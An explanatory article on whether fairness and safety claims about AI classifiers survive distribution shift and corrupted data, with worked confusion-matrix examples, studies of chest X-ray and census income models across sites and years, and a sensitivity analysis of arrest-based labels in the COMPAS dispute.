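# Robustness of safety and fairness claims for AI systems under distribution shift and corrupted data

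## What does a claim of safety or fairness say, and what can change under it?

Organisations that build or buy artificial intelligence (AI) systems often state that a system is safe, or that it treats groups of people fairly. Such a claim usually rests on a test in which someone ran the system on a set of cases, counted its errors or harmful outputs, and compared the count with a standard. Those cases came from particular people at a particular time, and the system will be used on others. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use. The data may also have been wrong from the start, because of careless recording or tampering. A claim is robust to the extent that it stays true despite distribution shift and corrupted data.

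*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) points out that established approaches evaluate fairness relative to one fixed data distribution. It proposes defining fairness itself as stability when the distribution changes. More commonly, researchers define fairness on one distribution and then examine separately whether it carries over to another.

### The parts of a claim

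Suppose a hospital uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into two classes, to decide from chest X-rays which patients to refer to a specialist for suspected pneumonia. The hospital says the classifier is fair. In full, the claim might be that among people who attended the hospital last year, version 2 of the model refers patients with pneumonia at rates that differ by at most five percentage points between two groups, based on 2,000 records with a confirmed diagnosis. The full claim specifies a system, a measure, a population, a threshold and a body of evidence. The short form, "the model is fair", specifies only the system, so readers can't see from it most of the ways the claim could be false.

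The population is easy to get wrong. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) describe every such measurement as the amount of some concept in instances from a population. One of their examples is a search engine with a chat interface, whose makers want to know how often its answers stereotype people in typical use. If the makers sample prompts from red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad answers, they will vastly overestimate the rate. Conversely, if they sample only polite questions, they will learn little about how the search engine answers hostile users.

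A threshold determines whether a measured value passes or fails, and it often comes from law or convention. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) mentions the "80% rule". Under one formalization of this rule, there is disparate impact when one group's acceptance rate is at most four-fifths of the other's. The evidence limits how low a threshold anyone can justifiably claim to meet. If none of 300 test answers is harmful, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%, at the customary 95% confidence level.

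A claim can also assert more than was measured. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate three steps that people often conflate. Counting a language model's harmful replies is a measurement. Treating that count as a sign of the model's safety in high-stakes medical advice is an evaluation. Saying that the model is trustworthy, or ready for deployment, is a claim, and it needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond the measurement. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers by the same researchers, turns the framework into three questions: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match? If the distribution shifts after the test, a claim that matched the test may no longer do so.

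### Measures of fairness and safety

Most fairness measures for classifiers are calculated from a *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the system's decisions with the correct answers. For 1,000 of the hospital's patients, it might look like this.

| | Referred | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has pneumonia | 240 (true positives) | 60 (false negatives) | 300 |
| Does not | 70 (false positives) | 630 (true negatives) | 700 |

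The *prevalence* of pneumonia is 300 in 1,000, or 30%. The *true positive rate* is the share of sick patients whom the model refers, 240 of 300, or 0.8. The *false positive rate* is the share of healthy patients whom it refers, 70 of 700, or 0.1. The *acceptance rate* is the share of all patients whom it refers, 310 of 1,000, or 31%. The *precision* is the share of referred patients who are sick, 240 of 310, or 77%.

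Each fairness criterion requires one or more of these rates to be equal across groups. In the definitions below, Y is the truth (1 if the patient is sick), Ŷ is the decision (1 for a referral) and A is the group. *Demographic parity* requires equal acceptance rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | A). *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), so that people who qualify are equally likely to be accepted in every group. *Equalized odds* requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A), so that a positive decision is equally likely to be correct in every group.

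These are rival ideas of fairness, and choosing between them is not a technical matter. Hardt and colleagues, who introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity, had two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. It would also rule out a perfect predictor when the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs. But *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) notes that demographic parity suits settings such as employment or admissions, where law or policy may call for equal proportions.

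Chouldechova's own subject was COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the score's developer, replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both were right about the numbers. Chouldechova showed that prevalence p, precision and the error rates obey a fixed relation:

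false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate

If two groups have equal but imperfect precision and different prevalence p, their false positive and true positive rates cannot both be equal. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so the predictions could not have both equal precision and equal error rates across the two groups. The same equation matters for robustness because prevalence can also differ between years or places.

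A safety measure has a simpler form. It is the rate at which a specified harmful outcome occurs in a specified population of uses. "Harmful" needs a definition that a person or a program can apply to a case, and the rate needs a unit, such as answers, conversations or days of use. Like an acceptance rate, it is an average over different kinds of case. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of ordinary questions and to 20% of questions from people who are trying to provoke one. The overall rate is about 0.12% if one question in a thousand is hostile, but about 2.1% if one in ten is, roughly seventeen times higher even though the chatbot is unchanged.

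### Kinds of shift

Let x be the input (an X-ray, an application form, a question) and y the true outcome. The probability of a given pair (x, y) can be written as P(x) × P(y | x) or as P(y) × P(x | y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(y | x), stays the same. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) describe a version called population shift, which can occur when patients' ages, sexes, diets, habits or genetics differ between hospitals. A model that has learned the true relation still estimates the outcome probabilities correctly for each case. Its average error can still rise if hard cases become more common, and it can rise more in one group than in another. If the new cases lie outside the range of the training data,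 there is no guarantee that the model's estimates are correct.

Under *prevalence shift*, also called label shift, the share of positive cases, P(y), changes, but what positive and negative cases look like, P(x | y), stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia model trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, the model flags 5% of patients. Under covariate shift, the mix of X-rays has changed, but the model's prediction for each one is still valid. Under prevalence shift, perhaps because of an outbreak, a cough or a shadow on the lung is stronger evidence of pneumonia than it was in August. The model will then underestimate each patient's probability of disease, and the true rate may well exceed 5%. The 5% figure is consistent with both explanations, which call for different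 corrections. As Lipton and colleagues say, the problem cannot be solved without some assumption about what has stayed fixed.

*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and outcome, so that the same input implies a different outcome. (Prevalence shift also changes how likely a cough is to mean pneumonia, but only because pneumonia has become more common, while pneumonia patients cough as often as before.) *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a hazy, patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and after 2020 might label COVID-19. Castro and colleagues add that concept shift can also arise when two hospitals grade the same image by different rules. They see no clear remedy other than recalibrating the labels or annotating some of the data again.

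*A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* conjectures that the types of change occur together more often than not, since a single decision, such as new rules about which patients to include, can alter the inputs, the prevalence and the relation between them at once. The datasets in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* differed greatly in prevalence. At Duke, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from the company iCAD. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older.

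### Kinds of corrupted data

Under distribution shift, the conditions in which a system is used differ from those its data came from. Data can also be corrupted, so that they describe even their original conditions inaccurately. Corruption in the training data changes the system itself, while corruption in the test data distorts only the measurement of its safety or fairness.

Wrong labels move people between the rows of the confusion matrix. If the hospital diagnoses pneumonia only in patients the model refers, the 60 sick patients the model missed go into the records as healthy, and the true positive rate calculated from those records is 100%. A subtler version of this problem occurs when the recorded outcome is only a proxy for the outcome of interest, as an arrest is for an offence.

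Errors in recorded group membership can make a system look fairer than it is. If two groups are equally large and the records assign a random tenth of each to the other, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as 8.

People can also be missing from the data altogether, which produces *selection bias*. In Castro and colleagues' example, doctors send a patient for a biopsy only if a skin lesion already looks suspicious. A dataset of biopsy results is therefore unrepresentative of lesions in general, even though every record in it is accurate. Checking each record will not reveal this, because the lesions that were not biopsied are not in the dataset.

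Planted examples are data points that someone inserts to change what a system learns, a practice known as *poisoning*. In *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) consider an attacker who can replace a fraction of the training set with data points that have arbitrary inputs, labels and group membership.

Any change on this list can be accidental or deliberate. Konstantinov and Lampert observe that data from crowdsourcing or web scraping are prone to both kinds of error. Among shifts, prevalence may change because of an outbreak or because a vendor picked convenient test cases, and a chatbot's questions may turn hostile because its audience has grown or because one person is looking for a weakness. The resulting data can look similar. But some accidental changes cancel out, while someone choosing a change can look for the most damaging one, so theorists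 judge deliberate changes by their worst case rather than their average.

### What a change in prevalence does to a fair classifier

If the hospital's table of 1,000 patients holds for two equally large groups, A and B, then in each group prevalence is 30% and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Every measure is equal across the groups, so the hospital could truthfully claim demographic parity, predictive parity and equal opportunity at once. A vaccination campaign then lowers prevalence in group B to 10%. We assume that the remaining pneumonia patients look the same on an X-ray as pneumonia patients did before, and that healthy patients also look the same as before.

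| Per 1,000 patients | Group A | Group B after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Sick: referred / missed | 240 / 60 | 80 / 20 |
| Healthy: referred / not referred | 70 / 630 | 90 / 810 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Acceptance rate | 31% | 17% |
| Precision | 77% | 47% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 89% |

Equal opportunity and equalized odds still hold, but demographic parity now fails by 14 points and predictive parity by 30. Two of the hospital's three claims are now false, even though none of the system's parameters have changed. Accuracy in group B has risen, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement even though more than half of its referrals from that group are now unnecessary.

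Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, work out the general rule. The true and false positive rates are calculated separately among the sick and among the healthy, so it makes no difference to them how many of each there are. The other two measures mix sick and healthy together:

acceptance rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

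where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The acceptance rate moves in a straight line with prevalence, at a slope of TPR − FPR, which is 0.7 here; a fall of 20 points in prevalence therefore takes 14 points off. Under the 80% rule the hospital would have been in trouble well before that, once prevalence in group B dropped to about 21%. Precision follows a curve. If prevalence in group B halved again, to 5%, the acceptance rate would lose only another 3.5 points, but precision would drop from 47% to 30%.

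Asiaee and Aryan also prove that, in general, a classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity at two different sets of prevalences unless its true and false positive rates are equal, which makes it useless, or the changes in prevalence in the two groups stand in one exact ratio. In this example, prevalence would have to fall by the same amount in both groups. In their simulations, the gap in equalized odds stayed near 0.03 however far prevalence moved, while the gap in demographic parity grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. In one simulation, resetting the cut-off for each group reduced the gap in demographic parity from 0.106 to 0.020 but increased the gap in equalized odds from 0.029 to about 0.15.

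These changes don't by themselves show that the hospital has become less fair. A perfect classifier would now refer 30% of group A and 10% of group B, an even wider gap, and few people would call that unjust. The fall in precision is harder to dismiss, because it means needless examinations for healthy people in one group. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and this applies to changes over time as much as to a single test.

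The result that equal opportunity survives depends on the assumption that sick patients go on looking the same. Asiaee and Aryan built their test data to satisfy this assumption, so their experiments confirm the algebra but do not show how often it holds in hospitals or banks. There is reason to doubt that it holds in medicine. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* argues that the underlying difference between sites is the prevalence of a disease's causes. A vaccine that removes one cause of pneumonia leaves the cases due to others, and these may look different on an X-ray. Severity can shift as well. According to *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, a test developed among patients whom doctors already suspect of having a disease will typically catch a smaller share of the sick when used for screening in primary care,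 where the disease is rarer. If the cases left in group B were milder and the classifier caught only 60% of them, equal opportunity would fail too, by 20 points.

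## Does fairness measured in one place hold in another?

A hospital that buys a classifier often has to rely on a fairness test that someone else ran on other patients. Researchers can check how well such results hold elsewhere by training a model on data from one place and comparing its fairness gap there with its gap on data from another place.

### Chest X-ray models on outside data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with six public collections of chest X-rays in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained mainly on MIMIC-CXR, from Boston. The outside data were CheXpert from Stanford, the NIH and SIIM collections from Bethesda in Maryland, PadChest from Alicante in Spain and VinDr from Hanoi. Each model learned one of four tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) or an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly),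 or recognising an X-ray with no abnormality. The researchers grouped patients by age, by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. They trained one model on the Boston data for every combination of task, patient grouping, training algorithm (six), algorithm settings (12 for each) and random starting point (three), which made 3,456 models.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a model misclassified sick patients as healthy. After ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 80 to 100 and those aged 18 to 40 could reach 30 percentage points. It was 20 points for enlarged hearts, and algorithms designed to reduce the gap could close it in Boston with almost no loss of overall accuracy.

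The researchers then tested the models' overall accuracy on the outside data using the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In all 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere.

Fairness carried over much less reliably. For effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between a model's gap in Boston and its gap outside was 0.98, so ranking the models by their Boston gaps would have put them in nearly the right order for the outside data. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race together, the correlation was −0.50, meaning that models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations, and positive but below 0.5 in three more.

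These correlations measure how models compare with one another, not how large the gaps are. Even with a correlation of 0.98, every gap could double at a new hospital. The results for race rest on less evidence than the others because CheXpert is the only external dataset that records race.

Accuracy carries over to new places better than fairness does, probably in part because of how the two are calculated. A model that has learned to recognise fluid on an X-ray can do so at any hospital, which raises its accuracy in every group. But a fairness gap is one group's error rate minus another's, so this shared benefit largely cancels out, and the gap that remains may depend on local circumstances.

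### Why a gap changes

Yang and colleagues break down the gap between groups 1 and 2 at a new site as follows:

outside gap = home gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

This is true by definition, but it separates what developers can measure on their own data from what they cannot. One model, trained on the Stanford data to recognise X-rays with no abnormality, wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at nearly the same rate on that data (a gap of −0.1 points). On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women but only 0.8 points for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

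If the cut-off for a positive decision is fixed, a group's error rates depend on what its members' X-rays look like. As in the vaccination example, a change in prevalence alone does not alter those rates. But Yang and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each dataset, to maximise a score that combines precision with the true positive rate. Precision varies with prevalence, so the best cut-off does too, and moving it can change error rates by different amounts in different groups.

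If a new hospital has more patients from one group, but each group is otherwise the same as before, a fixed model's gap between groups does not change. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* gives the example of a model that accepts 80% of one group and 40% of another. If the second group grows from half to three-quarters of the population, the overall acceptance rate falls from 60% to 50%, but the gap stays at 40 points. The paper still describes changes in the groups' shares as the primary driver of bias in deployment, but evidence from medicine suggests that changes within the groups matter at least as much.

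*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) lists conditions under which a fixed model's fairness gap is guaranteed to stay the same in a new setting. The gap in demographic parity stays the same if the distribution of inputs within each group does. The gap in equalized odds stays the same if, within each group, the distribution of inputs stays the same among sick people and among healthy people, even if prevalence changes.

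They then examined two real cases. In the first, a model identified skin conditions from photographs. The researchers trained it on 12,024 cases from a teledermatology service in two American states and applied it to 1,843 cases from Colombia. In the second, a model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay for more than three days. They trained it on the general units of a Boston hospital and applied it to the hospital's cardiac units. The table gives the largest difference in accuracy between groups, in percentage points. (For skin conditions, a prediction counts as accurate if the right answer is among the model's top three.)

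| Model and move | Groups | Gap at home | Gap after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions, United States to Colombia | Age | 1.05 | 12.86 |
| Length of stay, general to cardiac units | Sex | 1 | 2.7 |
| Length of stay, general to cardiac units | Age | about 7 | about 7 |
| Length of stay, after a fairness correction | Age | 0.8 | 11.4 |

The disadvantage shifted between age groups in the third row, even though the result looks like a success. Patients aged 45 to 64 got worse predictions than other age groups in the general units and better ones in the cardiac units. This may explain the last row, where the researchers had adjusted the predictions to equalise error rates between age groups. The adjustment almost removed the gap in the general units, for which they had designed it, but the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units.

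Schrouff and colleagues compared the skin data from the two countries one variable at a time, weighting the records to balance the factors that might influence each variable. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44, compared with 40 in the United States. Among patients of the same age and sex, three skin conditions differed in frequency. Among patients who also had the same condition, the images differed: for one condition in older women, a typical case had five photographs in Colombia and three in the United States. The researchers call this combination of changes a compound shift, and it breaks the conditions for both fairness measures. Many correction methods assume that only one thing has changed. The tests can indicate a problem but may miss one when samples are small, so a clean result does not guarantee that fairness will carry over.

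### Does removing demographic information help?

A model trained only to detect disease usually also retains information about patients' age, sex and race. It can then use a *demographic shortcut*, a correlation between group and disease that exists in the data but has no clinical basis. Suppose enlarged hearts are more common among the older patients in one dataset because of how the hospital selected patients. A model can then give a higher disease score to anyone who looks older on an X-ray, and it will miss more cases in younger patients.

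Removing the shortcut closes the part of the gap it caused, but doesn't address differences that first appear at another hospital. If the new hospital X-rays its frailest patients in bed with a portable machine, poorer images may cause more missed diagnoses among older patients, even if the model retains little information about age. A method may also eliminate the gap at the original hospital by offsetting one source of error with another, in which case the gap reopens when either source changes. In the Boston experiment, the models that best combined small gaps with high accuracy were often no longer the best on outside data.

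Yang and colleagues therefore looked for a better way to choose a model using only home data. They compared eight selection rules across 42 combinations of outside dataset, task and grouping, and measured how much less fair each rule's choice was on outside data than the fairest model available. Choosing the model with the smallest fairness gap on home data did worse, on average, than choosing the one that retained the least demographic information. To measure how much each model retained, they froze it and trained a second model to predict patients' demographics from its internal features. Among the training algorithms, one that penalises a model for retaining demographic information gave the smallest average fairness gap on outside data.

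The reported p-value for the comparison of rules, about 10⁻⁹³, overstates the certainty of the result. It is far too small to come from 42 comparisons and presumably reflects the 1,000 random resamples the researchers drew from them. The 42 settings also come from only five outside datasets.

Removal can itself create a gap if taken too far. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) distinguish two goals. A developer can make a model's internal features look the same across groups overall, which leads to demographic parity, or only among people with the same outcome, which leads to equalized odds. When prevalence differs between groups, demographic parity forces the model to make mistakes, because the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in prevalence. With prevalences of 30% and 10%, as after the vaccination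 campaign, they must total at least 20 percentage points, however clear the X-rays are.

In one of their tabular datasets, pursuing the first goal cut the gap in demographic parity from 0.30 to 0.01 but raised the gap in equalized odds from 0.05 to 0.31. For fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, the gap in equalized odds fell from 0.10 to 0.05 under the first goal and to 0.02 under the second. The removal of demographic information was incomplete, since a second model could still recover group membership better than chance. Parikh and colleagues suspect that incomplete removal also explains the benefits reported in earlier work. If they are right, the Boston experiment supports reducing demographic information but not eliminating it.

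They also tested the two goals under a change in prevalence. The first goal had brought the gap in demographic parity down to 0.02, but it grew to 0.19 after the change, while the gap in equalized odds stayed low under the second goal (0.05 before, 0.03 after). These results agree with Asiaee and Aryan's algebra, but the test has the same weakness as their simulations because the researchers changed prevalence only by deleting records.

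A further result casts doubt on the link between how much demographic information a model encodes and how unfair it is. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) built disease classifiers on different layers of a large pre-trained X-ray model. The early layers retained the least information about race, but the classifiers built on them had the largest AUROC gaps between groups. This does not flatly contradict the Boston experiment, which covered far more models and measured missed diagnoses at a cut-off instead of AUROC. Gupta and colleagues also used a single dataset, so they did not test whether fairness in one place holds in another. Still, their result suggests that choosing the model that encodes the least demographic information is at best a fallback for when nobody can get data from the place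 where the model will be used.

### Income models across states and years

Outside medicine, much of the research on fairness has relied on UCI Adult, a dataset of 48,842 Americans from a 1994 census survey. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. By 2021, more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness had used it. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) used the original survey records to reconstruct the dataset with 49,531 people and their exact incomes, so that the threshold could be changed.

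UCI Adult's $50,000 income threshold had shaped earlier findings. In 1994, $50,000 was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A program that always answered "no" would have been correct for 88% of Black people. This helps explain why a standard model was more accurate for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than overall (85%), the reverse of the usual pattern. With a threshold near $25,000, close to the median income, achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more than at $50,000. A researcher who tested a fairness method only on UCI Adult could therefore have underestimated how much it reduces accuracy.

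Ding and colleagues also assembled newer census data for every state from 2014 to 2018. They trained income models on one state and tested them on the other 49. Accuracy and fairness could each rise or fall, and a model adjusted to satisfy demographic parity in its own state could violate it in another. Even when they trained and tested within the same state, one correction method reduced the gap by 10 points in some states and by almost nothing in others.

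*Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) has the best figures on the size of fairness gaps when a model is used in a new place. The researchers trained a simple linear model on each state's 2019 data and tested it on all the other states. California's model was among the better ones, but its median gap between White and Black people in the other states was 8.1 percentage points for false positive rates and 12.8 for false negative rates. A model trained on the whole country generally had smaller gaps than the state models.

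Standard fairness corrections generally reduced the gaps, but the corrected national model still had unusually large gaps between White and Black people in six states, including Montana and Iowa. Some of this may be noise. Montana's data included only 20 Black people, so one person could change an error rate by five percentage points or more.

Ghodsi and colleagues found that the national model tended to be fairer in states whose data resembled the national data, but there were clear exceptions. North Carolina's data were the most similar to those of other states and Massachusetts's were the least similar, yet the violation of equalized odds was larger in North Carolina (0.35 against 0.30).

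A more recent experiment is more encouraging. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) describes models trained on data from 20,000 Californians to predict who has public health insurance, and tested on eight states. Three existing fairness methods hardly differed from an ordinary model in any state. With the paper's own method, a statistical test rejected equal true positive rates in 4.9% of 800 cases, about as often as expected by chance if the rates were equal. However, the method's predictions were less accurate than its competitors' in Florida, Georgia and Texas, and a test on a sample of 5,000 can miss a real difference.

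Measured fairness changed less over time than between places. Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on data from each year up to 2018. Accuracy declined slightly, while the gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness correction. Existing unfairness therefore persisted, and in the 2018 national data an uncorrected model predicted a high income 17.7 percentage points more often for White people than for Black people.

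*Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) offers a clue to the difference between time and place. The inputs were mainly what shifted between states, while the outcome was mainly what shifted within a state between 2014 and 2018. A fixed model's acceptance rate in a group depends only on the group's inputs. If wages rise while people's ages, jobs and schooling stay much the same, the model keeps making much the same predictions. More of them will be wrong, so accuracy falls, but demographic parity barely changes. Equal opportunity could still have changed, and its stability suggests that the shift affected both groups in similar ways.

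The comparison also favours time over place, because the test over time used data from the whole country over four years, and the country changed less in that period than, for example, California differs from Mississippi. Four years of census data are therefore weak evidence about a hospital that has just bought new scanners or been through an epidemic.

### Foundation models and missing populations

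*Foundation models* are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. CheXzero, a foundation model for chest X-rays, learned from images and their written reports without disease labels, so in theory it had less opportunity to absorb labellers' biases. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on five of the six collections from the Boston experiment. On the Boston data, it wrongly cleared women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40 more often than others, and similar disparities appeared in the data from California, Maryland and Vietnam. On the Spanish data, the gap between women and men exceeded five points for 31 of 48 types of finding. Three radiologists who read 666 of the Stanford images had smaller gaps between groups than the model did.

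A large fairness gap measured in one place can persist in another, but a small gap gives little assurance that it will stay small. Corrections seem to carry over less well. *FairCLIP*, a fairness method for models that combine images and text, improved racial fairness by 34% over the uncorrected model when researchers applied it directly to chest X-rays. According to *AdFair-CLIP* (2025), the improvement was only 14% after transfer learning to a new task, while the paper's own method kept a 32% improvement.

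A small gap may also mean only that a model performs equally badly for every group. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports that several general-purpose and medical models had small fairness gaps on the Boston X-rays but performed much worse overall than the leading models. The income model trained on Puerto Rico's data had small gaps in false negative rates because it predicted that hardly anyone earned more than $50,000. A fairness gap is therefore hard to interpret without the error rates for each group.

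Sometimes a model fails an entire population that was missing from its training data. In *The Case for Local AI Development* (Terespolsky, Yassi and colleagues, 2026), researchers ran an internationally trained tuberculosis model on about 2,000 X-rays of Southern African miners, many of whom had silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. In a map of the model's internal features, healthy and tuberculous lungs were well separated in the international images but mixed together in the miners' images. The researchers judged this by eye and did not measure a fairness gap. A gap measured only among the miners could have been small, because the harm lay in the difference between the miners and the patients the model was trained on.

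Few developers check for any of this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies. Of these, 27 had tested their model at a centre that contributed no training data, and accuracy there typically fell by about six percentage points. Only 11 had compared results between groups of mothers, and five of those found significant accuracy gaps of more than five points. None had specified in advance how large a gap would be acceptable.

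## How wrong can the data be before a fairness result fails?

A fairness gap can be wrong even in the setting where researchers measured it, because the underlying records may contain errors. Usually nobody knows how many records are wrong, but an analyst can still test the conclusion with *sensitivity analysis*. The analyst assumes that some share of the records is wrong, works out every value the fairness measure could then have, and raises the share until the original conclusion could fail. Readers can compare that share with what they know about how the data was produced.

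### Arrest as a stand-in for offence

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, for 2013 and 2014, and searched public records for later arrests. They treated scores of 5 or more as high risk, and counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These were the results for white defendants:

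| | Rated low risk | Rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |

The recorded reoffence rate is 39% (966 of 2,454). The false positive rate is 23% (349 of 1,488), the false negative rate is 48% (461 of 966), and the precision is 59% (505 of 854).

All of these figures use arrest as a proxy label for offending. Some people reoffend without being caught, and police may catch members of one group more often. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, cite surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although police arrest Black people for drug offences more than twice as often. (A proxy label can also come from a program, as when one language model grades another's answers.)

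Fogliato and colleagues asked how the COMPAS results would change if some white defendants were "hidden" reoffenders, who committed a new offence but escaped arrest. To simplify the algebra, they assumed that police arrest nobody falsely and that the records of Black defendants are correct. They call both assumptions implausible, and their supplement shows how to drop the second.

A hidden reoffender belongs in the bottom row of the table, but the records put them in the top row. Their column is not in doubt, because their COMPAS rating is known. So if hidden reoffenders make up a share α of the group, the only unknown is how many of them COMPAS rated high. The extreme cases are all and none, which give the bounds in the paper's Theorem 3.2:

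(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ true false positive rate ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α)

p₁₀ / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α) ≤ true false negative rate ≤ (p₁₀ + α) / (p₁₀ + p₁₁ + α)

p₁₁ / (p₀₁ + p₁₁) ≤ true precision ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₀₁ + p₁₁)

Each p is the share of the group in one cell of the table. The first subscript is 1 for people with a new arrest, and the second is 1 for people with a high rating, so p₀₁ is 349/2,454.

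The researchers considered α = 0.12, which would raise the white reoffence rate to the 51% recorded for Black defendants. About 296 white defendants would then have reoffended without it being recorded, leaving 1,192 who did not reoffend. If COMPAS rated all 296 high, its false positive rate for white defendants would be 4% (53 of 1,192). If it rated all 296 low, the rate would be 29% (349 of 1,192). The same calculation applies to the other two measures.

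| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 4% to 29% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

### What this does to the ProPublica dispute

In the scenario above, both groups reoffend equally often, yet the bounds still put the white false positive rate at least 15 points below the Black one and the white false negative rate above the Black one. ProPublica's main finding would therefore hold. This contradicts a popular reading of Chouldechova's proof and similar ones, that the unequal error rates were just a by-product of different reoffending rates.

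Northpointe's defence is more vulnerable. If COMPAS rated 52% of the hidden reoffenders high risk, the same share as among the white reoffenders whom police arrested, its precision would be 77% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, so predictive parity would fail by 14 points. The gap in false positive rates would grow from 21 points to 29.

Fogliato and colleagues prove that hidden reoffenders could not make both error-rate gaps smaller than they appear in the records. The false positive gap shrinks only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high-risk, and the false negative gap shrinks only if it rated more than 52% of them high-risk.

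Northpointe's supporters also pointed to *calibration*, which requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. COMPAS passes a standard statistical test of calibration against arrests, but 20 hidden white reoffenders, all with a score of 8, would be enough to make it fail. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any one score could be hidden, 30 would be needed. Passing a test that 20 or 30 people could reverse is weak evidence of fairness, although failing it because of one score would not mean that COMPAS is badly calibrated overall.

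Errors in the data can also make a calibrated score look biased. A risk score built for the study from Pennsylvania sentencing data appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it could have been calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest. Adjusting the score to match the arrest data might then have built a difference in policing into it.

The 12% scenario is itself demanding, because it requires that nearly a quarter of white reoffenders, and no Black ones, escaped arrest. For some crimes, it is doubtful that white offenders escape arrest more often at all. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 3.5 million police-recorded violent incidents in 16 states. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape, but generally arrested white offenders at higher rates for robbery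 and assault. Much of this difference arose because arrest rates were lower in areas where a larger share of offenders were Black.

So the hidden reoffenders might be disproportionately Black. By the same arithmetic, if the white records are correct, closing the false positive gap would take at least 502 hidden reoffenders among the 3,696 Black defendants (14%), all of them rated high by COMPAS. ProPublica's finding is fairly robust to this kind of error too.

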